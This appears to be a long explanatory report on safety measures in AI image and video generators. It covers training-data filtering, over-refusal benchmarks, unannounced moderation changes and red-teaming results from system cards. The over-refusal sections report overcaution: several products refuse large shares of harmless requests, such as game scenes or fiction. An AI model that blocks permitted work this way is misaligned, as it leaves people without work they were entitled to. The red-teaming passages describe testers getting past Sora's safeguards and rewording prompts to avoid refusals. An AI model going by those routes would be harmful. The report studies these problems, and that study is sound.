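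The argument returned in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In a Q&A titled *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company promised that the model would overcome many of the usual faults in hands and faces. Users instead got images that PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) described as Lovecraftian monsters. Many people, including Justin Maier, the head of the model-sharing site Civitai, blamed the filtering of unsafe images from the training data.

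Stability AI said in its research paper that it filtered explicit images before training, but it never said that this caused the bad anatomy. 404 Media, in *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, could not confirm the link and got no reply from the company, and Techzine called the explanation speculation. In its later *License Update*, the company admitted to problems with "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". An overly strict filter could make some poses rare, but they could also have been rare before filtering.

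Some users generated more accurate bodies by putting adult terms in the negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. Since changing the prompt improved the anatomy, the model must have learned more about bodies than its ordinary pictures showed. That fits poorly with the idea that its training data simply had too few images of bodies.

An independent comparison also fits poorly with the users' theory. In *BodyMetric*, Andreou, Vivek and colleagues (2024) trained a model on expert ratings to score how realistic a body looks, and used it to compare five generators on 100 prompts describing difficult poses. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which predates the strict filter, came last with −0.45, and version 2.1 scored −0.25. SDXL, from 2023, came first with 0.92, although Maier had said in December 2023 that filtering had made it worse at bodies too.

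These models differ in much more than their filters, so SDXL might have scored even higher with unfiltered data. The researchers didn't test version 2.0 or Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the two models people complained about. But if filtering does damage anatomy, other improvements can evidently outweigh the damage.

### What else a filter removes

OpenAI had already run a cleaner comparison in 2022, while preparing DALL·E 2. It trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on data without the violent and sexual images that OpenAI's classifiers had flagged. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered model drew more men than women.

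To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6%. The company suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. If the two words had started out equally common, these cuts would have left a split of about 48% "woman" to 52% "man". That shift is far too small to make pictures of CEOs all male, so the filter probably affected some kinds of picture much more than the overall counts suggest, or the model exaggerated the imbalance.

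OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and multiplied the training loss for that image by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, as if the training set contained it four times. With these weights, the changes in "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% either way, and the model's images became much more like the unfiltered model's.

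OpenAI set its filters to miss as little as possible, and they removed about 5% of the data, most of which didn't break its rules. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and relied more on narrow ones for the worst material, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against pictures of women.

Quality depends less on how much data is removed than on what that data contains. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI also deleted near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the images, and human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set. By contrast, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which developers removed every picture of a person and the resulting model could not draw people at all.

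Creţu and colleagues studied a filter between these extremes, one that removes pictures of children. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. Overall image quality, by a standard measure, changed significantly in only two comparisons. They then looked at individual concepts, using 50 images for each. On a dataset containing only pictures with faces, the filtered model had more trouble drawing a playground, and its pictures of a "woman" or a "mother" more often looked like paintings. On both datasets, the mothers looked older after filtering.

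A filter that removed fewer pictures by mistake fixed some of these effects but caused new ones. The researchers expect that a larger dataset would leave enough pictures of playgrounds for the model to learn from. They don't expect it to fix the shift in how mothers look, because a filter that removes more young mothers than old ones skews the remaining pictures however large the dataset is.

### The same model on different data

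None of this tests the claim that unsafe images help a model draw well. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing it in *No Safe Dose*. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator separately on seven sets of images that differed only in size and share of unsafe material, using the same architecture, settings and number of training steps each time.

The full set had 7.94 million images, nearly all of them made by other generators. A safety classifier flagged 96,000, or 1.2%. The researchers removed the flagged images to make a clean set. They also made sets with 5% and 9.6% flagged images by repeating some of them. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 requests for unsafe images, and used the classifier to judge the results.

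They measured quality on 30,000 ordinary captions with FID, CLIPScore and ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer (higher is better).

| Training images | Unsafe share (%) | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs (%) | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 | 28.1 | 26.1 | −1.226 |
| 7.94 million | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 | 27.9 | 26.0 | −1.191 |
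| 8.24 million | 5 | 412,000 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 26.1 | −1.189 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6 | 829,000 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 26.0 | −1.214 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 26.0 | −1.215 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 26.1 | −1.208 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 25.6 | −1.209 |

Removing unsafe images hardly changes the quality scores. The clean model has the worst FID and ImageReward scores of the seven models, but the margins are so small that the researchers see no systematic loss of quality.

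Unsafe images in the training data do make the model less safe. A small amount has a large effect, and each further addition has a smaller one. The models differed only on prompts meant to produce unsafe images. On the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe, so ordinary users would not notice whether the company had filtered the data.

The share of unsafe images in the training data matters more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into 8 million images (a 1.2% share) and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million (9.6%). The share matters because every run used the same number of images, 25.6 million counting repeats (100,000 steps of 256 images). At a 1.2% share, training used about 310,000 unsafe images, counting repeats, whether the set held 1 million images or 8 million, compared with about 2.5 million at 9.6%.

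A higher share of unsafe pictures also means that the model trains on them more often, which could itself explain the difference. So Friedrich and colleagues trained another model at 0.6% for twice as long, so that it trained on unsafe pictures 310,000 times, as the 1.2% model had. Its rate of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% halfway through to 18.8% at the end, while the 1.2% model had reached 20.0% on the same prompts. This suggests that the share itself matters, though the gap is modest and the 0.6% model is a single run.

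The results also vary by chance. When the researchers trained the clean and the 1.2% models five times each, the clean model averaged 17.7% and the 1.2% model averaged 21.8%. Single results for the clean model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so the headline figure of 16.6% is less exact than it looks. The averages still differ by about 4 points.

### Why a clean training set is not enough

A model that has never trained on an unsafe image can still generate one by combining things it learned from harmless images. If it learned kitchen knives, frightened faces and red liquid from three harmless sets of photographs, a user can prompt it for all three together. Friedrich and colleagues reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others.

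To check whether the filter had missed unsafe images, the researchers kept only pictures that four different classifiers all labeled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the clean set. The share of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. The use of artificial training data doesn't explain the remaining unsafe outputs either, since a model trained on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered in the original way, had a higher share, 23.1%.

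The text encoder accounts for part of the problem. Developers usually take the encoder ready-made, so it already encodes the meanings of violent and sexual words, however clean the images are. When the researchers trained the generator with SafeCLIP, an encoder tuned to suppress such meanings, the clean model's unsafe outputs fell to 9.6%. Removing a single "unsafe" direction from the ordinary encoder's output had no such effect, so the researchers attribute most of the remaining problem to the network that generates the image.

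Some of those outputs may not be unsafe. The four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same images from the clean model. Early in training, soon after the models stopped producing pure noise, the main classifier flagged 33.5% of the clean model's images, twice as many as at the end. In a later test, the researchers also saw the classifier flag broken images, so it may sometimes mistake a malformed body for an injured one.

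Filtering works best on content that a model can generate only if it was trained on examples of it. Nudity rose from 2.7% of all outputs with clean data to 5.1% with the highest share of unsafe training images. Weapons made up more of the flagged training images than nudity did (37.5% against 27.9%), yet their share of outputs rose by less than one percentage point. Hateful scenes, which depend on context, showed no clear trend.

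Further training on safe images can also reduce the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on about 3,000 safe, attractive pictures, as developers often do to improve a model's style. The share of the clean model's outputs that were unsafe rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and its lead over the 1.2% model shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers suspect that a model that gets better at generating images in general also gets better at generating unsafe ones.

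### Could the scores have missed damage to bodies?

Automatic metrics could miss errors in anatomy. FID and CLIPScore missed large losses of accuracy in safety-tuned models, and ImageReward is no better with anatomy. Andreou and colleagues had experts repair only the bodies in generated pictures, and in two of the three examples shown, ImageReward scored the unrepaired version higher. Hands are harder still to assess because they fill so little of the picture, and *HandEval* (2025) reports that measures designed for whole images do poorly on them. TIFA would be of limited help, since Andreou and colleagues note that questions about anatomy are hard to write for it.

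FID is too insensitive in this experiment to show that removing 1.2% of the training data did no harm. The model trained on only 100,000 images had a better FID than the one trained on 8 million (26.5 against 27.9), despite having 99% less training data. On another measure, its pictures for the 10,000 safety prompts were about twice as far from the reference images, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety.

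The same caution applies to SafeCLIP, which scored about as well as the ordinary CLIP encoder in this experiment but did badly on TIFA with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The generator in this experiment was trained with SafeCLIP from the start, which may avoid some of the damage.

The filter in this experiment was also much gentler than the Stability AI filter people complained about, which removed a large share of the images of people from the company's training data. Nude and sexual pictures made up about 40,000 of the flagged images, or 0.5% of the full set. The training data came largely from generators that already draw people fairly well, so the filtered set still contained many well-drawn bodies. The four-judge filter would have been a better test of aggressive filtering, but Friedrich and colleagues report no quality scores for it.

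The result therefore shows only that a developer can accurately remove a small share of unsafe images without hurting general quality. It doesn't show that the filter behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 did no harm to quality. A direct test would train two models on real photographs, one set filtered strictly and the other loosely, and have people judge the human bodies each model generates.

These results are less certain to hold for larger models and datasets. A version with 3.6 billion parameters was about as safe as the smaller one, but the researchers tested only one family of models at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, and they didn't use reinforcement learning. LAION-5B, which was used to train earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, has more than 600 times as many images as their full set. With that much data, even a strict filter may leave enough examples of most poses, though rare ones could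 still disappear.

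## How many harmless requests do the safeguards refuse?

Filters that only block requests or finished images don't affect picture quality, but they do block some harmless requests. The share they block depends mostly on the subject. Measured rates are below 1% for ordinary creative requests, but range from almost zero to more than half for harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, depending on the product.

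### Why filters misfire

A filter infers a user's purpose from words or pixels, and harmless requests often resemble harmful ones in both. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused a prompt for an "escape from the mental hospital map".

Filters sometimes refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues paired each harmless prompt in their OVERT test set with a harmful version. In one pair, the refused prompt was the harmless one, which asked for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes. The harmful version asked for realistic smugglers doing the same in a warehouse. On prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless ones and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% and 67%.

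Checks on the finished image make different mistakes. FLUX1.1-Pro, which relies on such a check, refused 86.5% of harmless prompts with a violent theme but only 10% of harmful prompts about private individuals. Blood is visible in an image, but nothing in the image shows whether a home address belongs to a real person.

Better classifiers make fewer errors, but the company still has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Harmful requests are rare, so wrongly blocking even a small share of the harmless ones can mean many refusals.

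Suppose 1 request in 200 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are harmful and the filter catches about 48 of them. It also blocks 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. In general,

$$\frac{\text{harmless requests blocked}}{\text{harmful requests blocked}}=\frac{f(1-h)}{c\,h},$$

where $f$ is the false-alarm rate, $h$ the share of requests that are harmful and $c$ the share of those that the filter catches. Here the ratio is 4.2, so about four in five blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter handles 98% of harmless requests correctly. To bring the ratio down to one, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.5%. If 1 request in 20 were harmful, the same filter would block only 0.4 harmless requests for each harmful one.

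Adding filters makes this worse. Two filters that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and make their mistakes independently, together block almost 4%.

### What one more layer costs

OpenAI measured this effect in its 2025 image generator. It tested the system with only the prompt and output filters, and again with the chat model also able to refuse. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates.

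| Test requests | Unsafe output, filters only (%) | Unsafe output, with chat refusals (%) | Allowed requests refused, filters only (%) | Allowed requests refused, with chat refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red-teamers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Machine-written to probe the rules | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Modelled on real use | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the human red-teamers' requests, letting the chat model refuse cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. That is worthwhile only if one thinks an unsafe picture is more than five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which it plainly is for some categories. On the realistic requests, unsafe output fell and wrongful refusals rose by about 0.3 points each.

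The last row is the best guide to what ordinary users experienced. Its rate of 0.7% is low, but applied to the 4 billion images a week that people now make with OpenAI's products, it would mean about 28 million refusals a week.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives similar figures for video. OpenAI ran red-teamers' prompts through a version of the model that does not refuse, then tested its production filters on the resulting videos. The filters wrongly blocked 0.9% of harmless videos in the category of extremism and hate, 3.0% in violence and gore, and 5.4% in self-harm. They also blocked 99.7% of harmful self-harm videos, a higher share than in any other category. Both self-harm figures are consistent with a low threshold for blocking.

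### Requests that only sound dangerous

OVERT, the largest test of over-refusal in image generators, contains 4,600 harmless and 1,785 harmful prompts in nine categories. For most categories, Cheng and colleagues took harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into image requests. For violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote the prompts directly. Gemini then removed any prompts it classified as harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and found that more than 92% of those Gemini had classified as harmless were harmless. Finally, the researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused.

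They tested four models, including DALL·E 3, which they used both through OpenAI's interface for developers (the API) and in ChatGPT. They set FLUX1.1-Pro to its strictest level and gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 an external safety checker. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each system refused, from a subset of 1,800 prompts (900 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT). The last row shows how often each system either refused a harmful prompt or drew something harmless in response.

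| Subject of the prompt | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 (API) | DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | FLUX1.1-Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Public facts about organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
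| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average** | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| **Harmful prompts handled safely** | 57.5 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 19.5 |

DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts about private individuals in ChatGPT and 7.5% of them through the API. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the product around it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter policies for the general public. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost no prompts, whether harmless or harmful.

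Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean that both measures put the results in exactly the same order. Ranking only the five averages in the table gives 0.7, because DALL·E 3 through the API was safer than both Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro but refused fewer harmless prompts than either. The researchers credit this result to a text filter built on a language model. Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better filter can reduce both, so the researchers' description of the trade-off as fundamental is too strong.

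These rates are a poor guide to daily use, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to provoke refusals. Some of the refusals were also defensible, since a filter should block a harmful picture even when the prompt is innocent. Three AI judges found harmful content in between 5% and 11% of each system's responses to the harmless prompts, and the figure reached 24.5% for copyright prompts.

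Whether a request counts as "harmless" also depends on a policy. OVERT treats the use of copyrighted works in teaching as fair, but a cautious company might not. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for celebrities, fictional characters and logos in March 2026. All eleven commercial models refused some requests, but the number refused varied substantially between models. Requests for logos got through most often. Some prompts described a character without naming it, as a user with no wish to copy anything might do.

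Rewriting the prompts about illegal activities lowered DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

### Newer systems

OVERT tested models from 2023 and 2024. No test as large covers their successors, but several smaller tests from 2026 suggest that refusals have become rare on ordinary requests and are still inconsistent on sensitive ones.

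*AtelierEval* (2026) compares how well people and language models write prompts for tasks that experts designed. Flux-Pro refused five of 7,200 prompts, and no other generator refused any. The tasks avoided risky subjects, so this refusal rate is close to the lowest one could expect.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate on scenes that tend to bring out stereotypes, such as a mover helping with a relocation or a person sprinting on a track. The requests didn't specify the trait under study, such as gender or race. GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for 0.3% of them, and Google's Nano Banana 2 for 21.2%. Most of the missing images were for prompts about race, religion and professions. The count doesn't separate safety blocks from other failures, but ordinary faults would not cluster around those subjects.

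*FVH-Bench* (2026) tests requests for pictures that don't look shocking but are dangerous because of what someone could do with them. Google's Nano Banana 2 refused 2.99% of these requests, close to the 2.45% average across eleven generators, while GPT Image 2 refused 5.38%. Nano Banana 2 therefore apparently refused harmless everyday scenes about seven times as often as these harmful pictures. The two test sets differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect from filters that react more to sensitive words than to likely consequences.

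When a generator mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the user would usually prefer an altered picture to an error message. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave harmful output less often than Gemini 2.5, but mostly because it refused. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to break the rules, the main model drew a safe image 77% of the time, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of the attempts, and 1.09% got through. On sexual prompts, however, the safeguards blocked 89.1%. A count of refusals leaves out harmless requests that the model altered unnecessarily.

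Unlike OpenAI's cards for its 2025 image and video generators, the Images 2.5 card gives no over-refusal rate, so the remaining evidence is anecdotal. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the API repeatedly blocking GPT Image 2 pictures as sexual when ChatGPT would make them. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for DALL·E 3. One customer's complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, and nobody outside the company can tell.

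### Rules that change without notice

Even a careful measurement may soon be out of date. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent the same 400 prompts to three image services every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024, for a total of 7,200 requests per service. They started with 200 news headlines about eight politicians, some adapted from one politician to another. They had GPT-4o turn each headline into a request for a photograph, and also used one rephrased version of each request.

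OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests and Stability AI 14.8%. StarryAI, a smaller service aimed at artists, blocked none.

Stability AI's block rate changed abruptly, which its average doesn't show. The company blocked almost nothing until late October, about two weeks before the vote, when the rate jumped to roughly 64%. It stayed high until two weeks after the election. For people on the presidential tickets, the rate was 96%. The company never announced the change, according to *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. The results of a mid-October audit would have been out of date within a week.

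OpenAI's blocking looked steadier from week to week, but whether it blocked any single request was close to arbitrary. When it blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the rephrased version only 25% of the time. Most prompts it ever blocked got through in more than half the weeks. Across all services, only three prompts were blocked every week. Stability AI blocked two of them, and both contained words such as "sex" or "sexual". One was a story about a politician's daughter deleting social media posts, and the other was an accusation of covering up harassment.

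OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it accepted, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for an energetic Caucasian male politician. The statistics don't count this as a refusal because the user got a picture, even though it showed no particular politician. Greene and colleagues note that the rewriting made the system much less useful for political deepfakes. It also made the system much less useful for legitimate pictures of politicians.

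These block rates don't measure over-refusal, because some safeguards exist to stop realistic photographs of politicians at events that never happened. OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the election. But whether a request deserved blocking did not depend on whether it was made in September or November, or on which of the two wordings it used. Shapiro argues that companies with this much control over what people can make should face regular public audits, since nothing obliges them to disclose their policies.

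### Google's over-correction

The best-known case of misfiring safeguards involved Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, about three weeks after image generation launched in Gemini, Google paused the feature for pictures of people. Users had posted Gemini's images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Gemini also reportedly refused requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. Cheng and colleagues cite this case as a reason for building OVERT.

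Google gave two explanations. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless prompts altogether.

Google was trying to correct a real bias. When OpenAI tested prompts such as "a doctor", which leave a person's race and gender open, DALL·E 3 drew white people 90% of the time and men 86%. Its 2025 successor still drew white people 67% of the time and men 79%. Dai and colleagues asked four recent models for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four drew a white couple.

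It is hard to know when to intervene. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotyped pictures by rewriting prompts or by steering the embedding. A combined score for bias and accuracy improved by up to 9.5 points when they specified which stereotype a prompt evoked, but by at most 2.9 when the method had to find the stereotype in a database. A general instruction to vary the people in a picture provides even less information about when to intervene, so it applies to a 1943 German soldier as well as to a doctor.

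OpenAI tests whether its image generators wrongly change people's appearance when it is already determined by history or the prompt, as with the founding fathers of the United States. DALL·E 3 matched expectations 92% of the time, and OpenAI's 2025 image generator 97%.

### The case for fewer limits

Many artists and some people inside the companies think the safeguards should block much less. Satire is their best example, because a caricature of a politician has to look like the politician. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in 2025. Its DALL·E models had tried to block images of every public figure, but the company switched to letting public figures opt out, and gave satire and political speech among its reasons. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm.

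The move was incomplete. The same 2025 generator refused to imitate the style of any living artist, and the card for Images 2.5 lists religious satire among the content OpenAI guards against, alongside fabricated and compromising pictures of real people. Mocking a religion is legal in many countries and has a long history in art.

Film and games are the other main examples. Storyboards for a murder scene and illustrations for crime fiction have to show the crime. At its strictest setting, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of harmless violent prompts, which would make it impractical for this work.

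Some argue that companies should restrict only what the law does. Legislatures publish their laws and courts hear appeals, whereas Stability AI changed its rules overnight and told nobody. They see a generator as a tool like a camera, and think the person who publishes a defamatory or fraudulent picture should answer for it. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), an audit that found wide differences in strictness between platforms, also reports that every prompt it used returned thousands of results in a Google image search, so blocking those prompts did little to keep the subject matter from anyone.

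People who appear in harmful images have a good reply to complaints about refusals. A refused artist loses some time and can try another tool, but someone whose face appears in a fake nude did not choose to take part and usually learns of the picture after others have copied it. Only then can the victim take legal action, and only if they can find out who made the picture. If a company does no more than the law requires, people also get the least protection in the countries with the weakest laws. The comparison with image search fails here too, because a generator doesn't find an existing picture but makes a new one of a person who never posed for it.

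An opt-out is also an incomplete solution, because the people at risk have to request protection themselves. For Sora 2, OpenAI instead blocked depictions of real people unless they had agreed to appear. That protects private individuals far better, but it also blocks satire of any politician who hasn't agreed.

In much of this disagreement, the two sides have different pictures in mind. Refusing to depict a heroin smuggler in a video game protects nobody, and allowing fictional crime and violence would meet a large part of the artists' complaint without exposing any real person. Strict protection of real people also need not mean refusing many harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the filters stopped 98.4% of harmful sexual videos that used a person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones. They did worse on videos without a likeness, stopping 96.0% of the harmful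 ones and wrongly blocking 3.8% of the harmless ones.

Political satire is harder to filter. Someone can post a realistic picture of a candidate in handcuffs as a joke or as a lie, and a filter that checks only the request and the picture can't distinguish the two.

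## What does red-teaming find, and what does it cost?

Developers decide how strict to make their filters partly based on what red-teamers get past them. Testing before release finds gaps, and developers close many of them, but it covers a tiny share of what users will later request. The clearest drawback of red-teaming is that it leads companies to postpone or restrict features. It also takes time, staff and computing, which companies don't put a price on in their safety documents.

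### How a company tests a generator

The tests start from a written policy. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), that model's policy covers sexual abuse of children, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, content that promotes suicide or teaches people to cause harm, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Bad medical advice is a bigger concern with chatbots than with image generators. The list omits fake pictures of real people, though Google's separate rules for users forbid misrepresentation.

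OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the next steps in unusual detail. OpenAI released Sora, a video generator, in December 2024. Early that year, testers tried a version without the safeguards planned for the product, which showed what the model itself could produce. From September to December, testers in nine countries tested successive versions of the product and examined more than 15,000 outputs. They typed both plain and deceptive requests, uploaded pictures and videos, including some of public figures, and tried Sora's editing tools in combination. The card lists 20 of these testers by name in its acknowledgments, along with the contractor Scale AI.

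The testers found kinds of requests that produced sexual content despite the safeguards, until OpenAI added more safeguards. They also found that the checks on uploads didn't stop users from having Sora turn a harmless picture into a prohibited sexual or violent clip or a deepfake, so OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger classifiers. It used the results to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. The testers kept receiving new versions, so they could test the fixes too.

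OpenAI then built automated tests from early users' requests, the red-teamers' prompts and prompts written by GPT-4. On roughly 200 samples of nudity and suggestive content, the checks on the input stopped 97.25%. Adding the checks on the finished video raised this to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample.

A separate filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the deceptive prompts in a test set of about 500 artificial prompts. About one in nine of the prompts it flagged was harmless, and that share would be higher in real use, where deceptive requests are rarer.

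Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) says that specialist teams do the red-teaming and that evaluators from outside the development team independently assess safety decisions. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an earlier image model, describes red-teaming by specialists and other recruits from inside the company, and a review by an internal safety council before launch.

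### The results for ChatGPT Images 2.0

In its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI names greater realism as the main new danger, because it could make political and sexual deepfakes more convincing. The other new danger is the model's ability to produce accurate diagrams, which concerned the bioweapons expert OpenAI consulted.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted the image as unsafe if the judgments agreed that it broke the rules. It then measured how many of the unsafe images the prompt check and the image check would have caught. In thinking mode, the first run produced so few unsafe images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get enough.

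| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe images the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Unsafe images the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Unsafe images at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Unsafe images both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
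| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two modes end up equally safe for different reasons. Standard mode generates many more unsafe images, but the filters catch nearly all of them. Thinking mode converts most harmful requests into safe ones, so fewer unsafe images reach the filters. The filters miss a larger share of these, probably because the conversion removes the blatant cases first and leaves the subtle ones.

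The table also shows that, in standard mode, adding the prompt check to the image check cut the number of unsafe images let through from 87 to 27. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, only about 20 would have got past both, so some images must be hard for both.

The true figure could be higher than 27, because OpenAI counts an unsafe picture as safe if the grader misses it. The grader and the image check are both AI models that reason about the same policies, so they may well miss some of the same unsafe pictures.

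Between Images 1.5 and 2.0, OpenAI retrained the model that checks prompts and images, expanded its monitoring and added the biology policy. It runs several separate evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors. Its tests used to match pictures against a list of forbidden categories, but OpenAI now judges whether a picture would do real harm. That is a sensible change, but it makes older results hard to compare with newer ones. The card also has no results for Images 1.5, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from it whether version 2.0 was safer than 1.5. OpenAI tested the biology filter on 772 images and reports only that it did about as well as the one for text.

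The September card for Images 2.5 makes comparison easier because OpenAI ran version 2.0 on the same test as the new models. Version 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of the prompts, and the two versions of Images 2.5 did so for 1.09% and 1.41%. Neither improvement was statistically significant. Version 2.0's rate was almost twice its April rate, but the two are not comparable because the prompts had changed and the safeguards may have too.

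Results for single categories are shakier still. Both versions of Images 2.5 scored a perfect 0% on extremism, against 2.56% for Images 2.0. The percentages in that category fit a set of just 39 prompts, in which case 2.56% is one picture. The highest true failure rate $p$ that would still give a clean result on 39 independent prompts 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{39}=0.05,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 7.4%. A perfect score on so few prompts is therefore compatible with a product that fails one time in fourteen on prompts of this kind.

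OpenAI also gave both versions of Images 2.5 questions from its cybersecurity and biology tests for language models and had them draw pictures containing their reasoning and a final answer. In April, it had reasoned that an image model poses no meaningful cybersecurity risk because it can't run code. Neither version reached the level that OpenAI treats as high risk, but it kept the stricter biology safeguards as a precaution.

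### What Google and xAI publish

Google publishes much less about its safety results than OpenAI does. The June 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image contains 130 quality scores, each with a margin of error, covering 13 kinds of task and ten model configurations, but no safety results. Google DeepMind describes the kinds of test it ran and refers readers to the underlying chat model's card for more on content safety. The November 2025 card for Nano Banana Pro and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for Nano Banana 2, follow the same pattern.

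The video models are no better documented. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes red-teaming by people outside the development team and automated red-teaming at scale, but gives no failure rates. The Imagen 4 card does include a comparison, rating the model "similar to or better than" Imagen 3 on violence, hate and sexual content, but it gives no figure for either model, so readers can learn little about how often they fail. Google has since released newer models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, from November.

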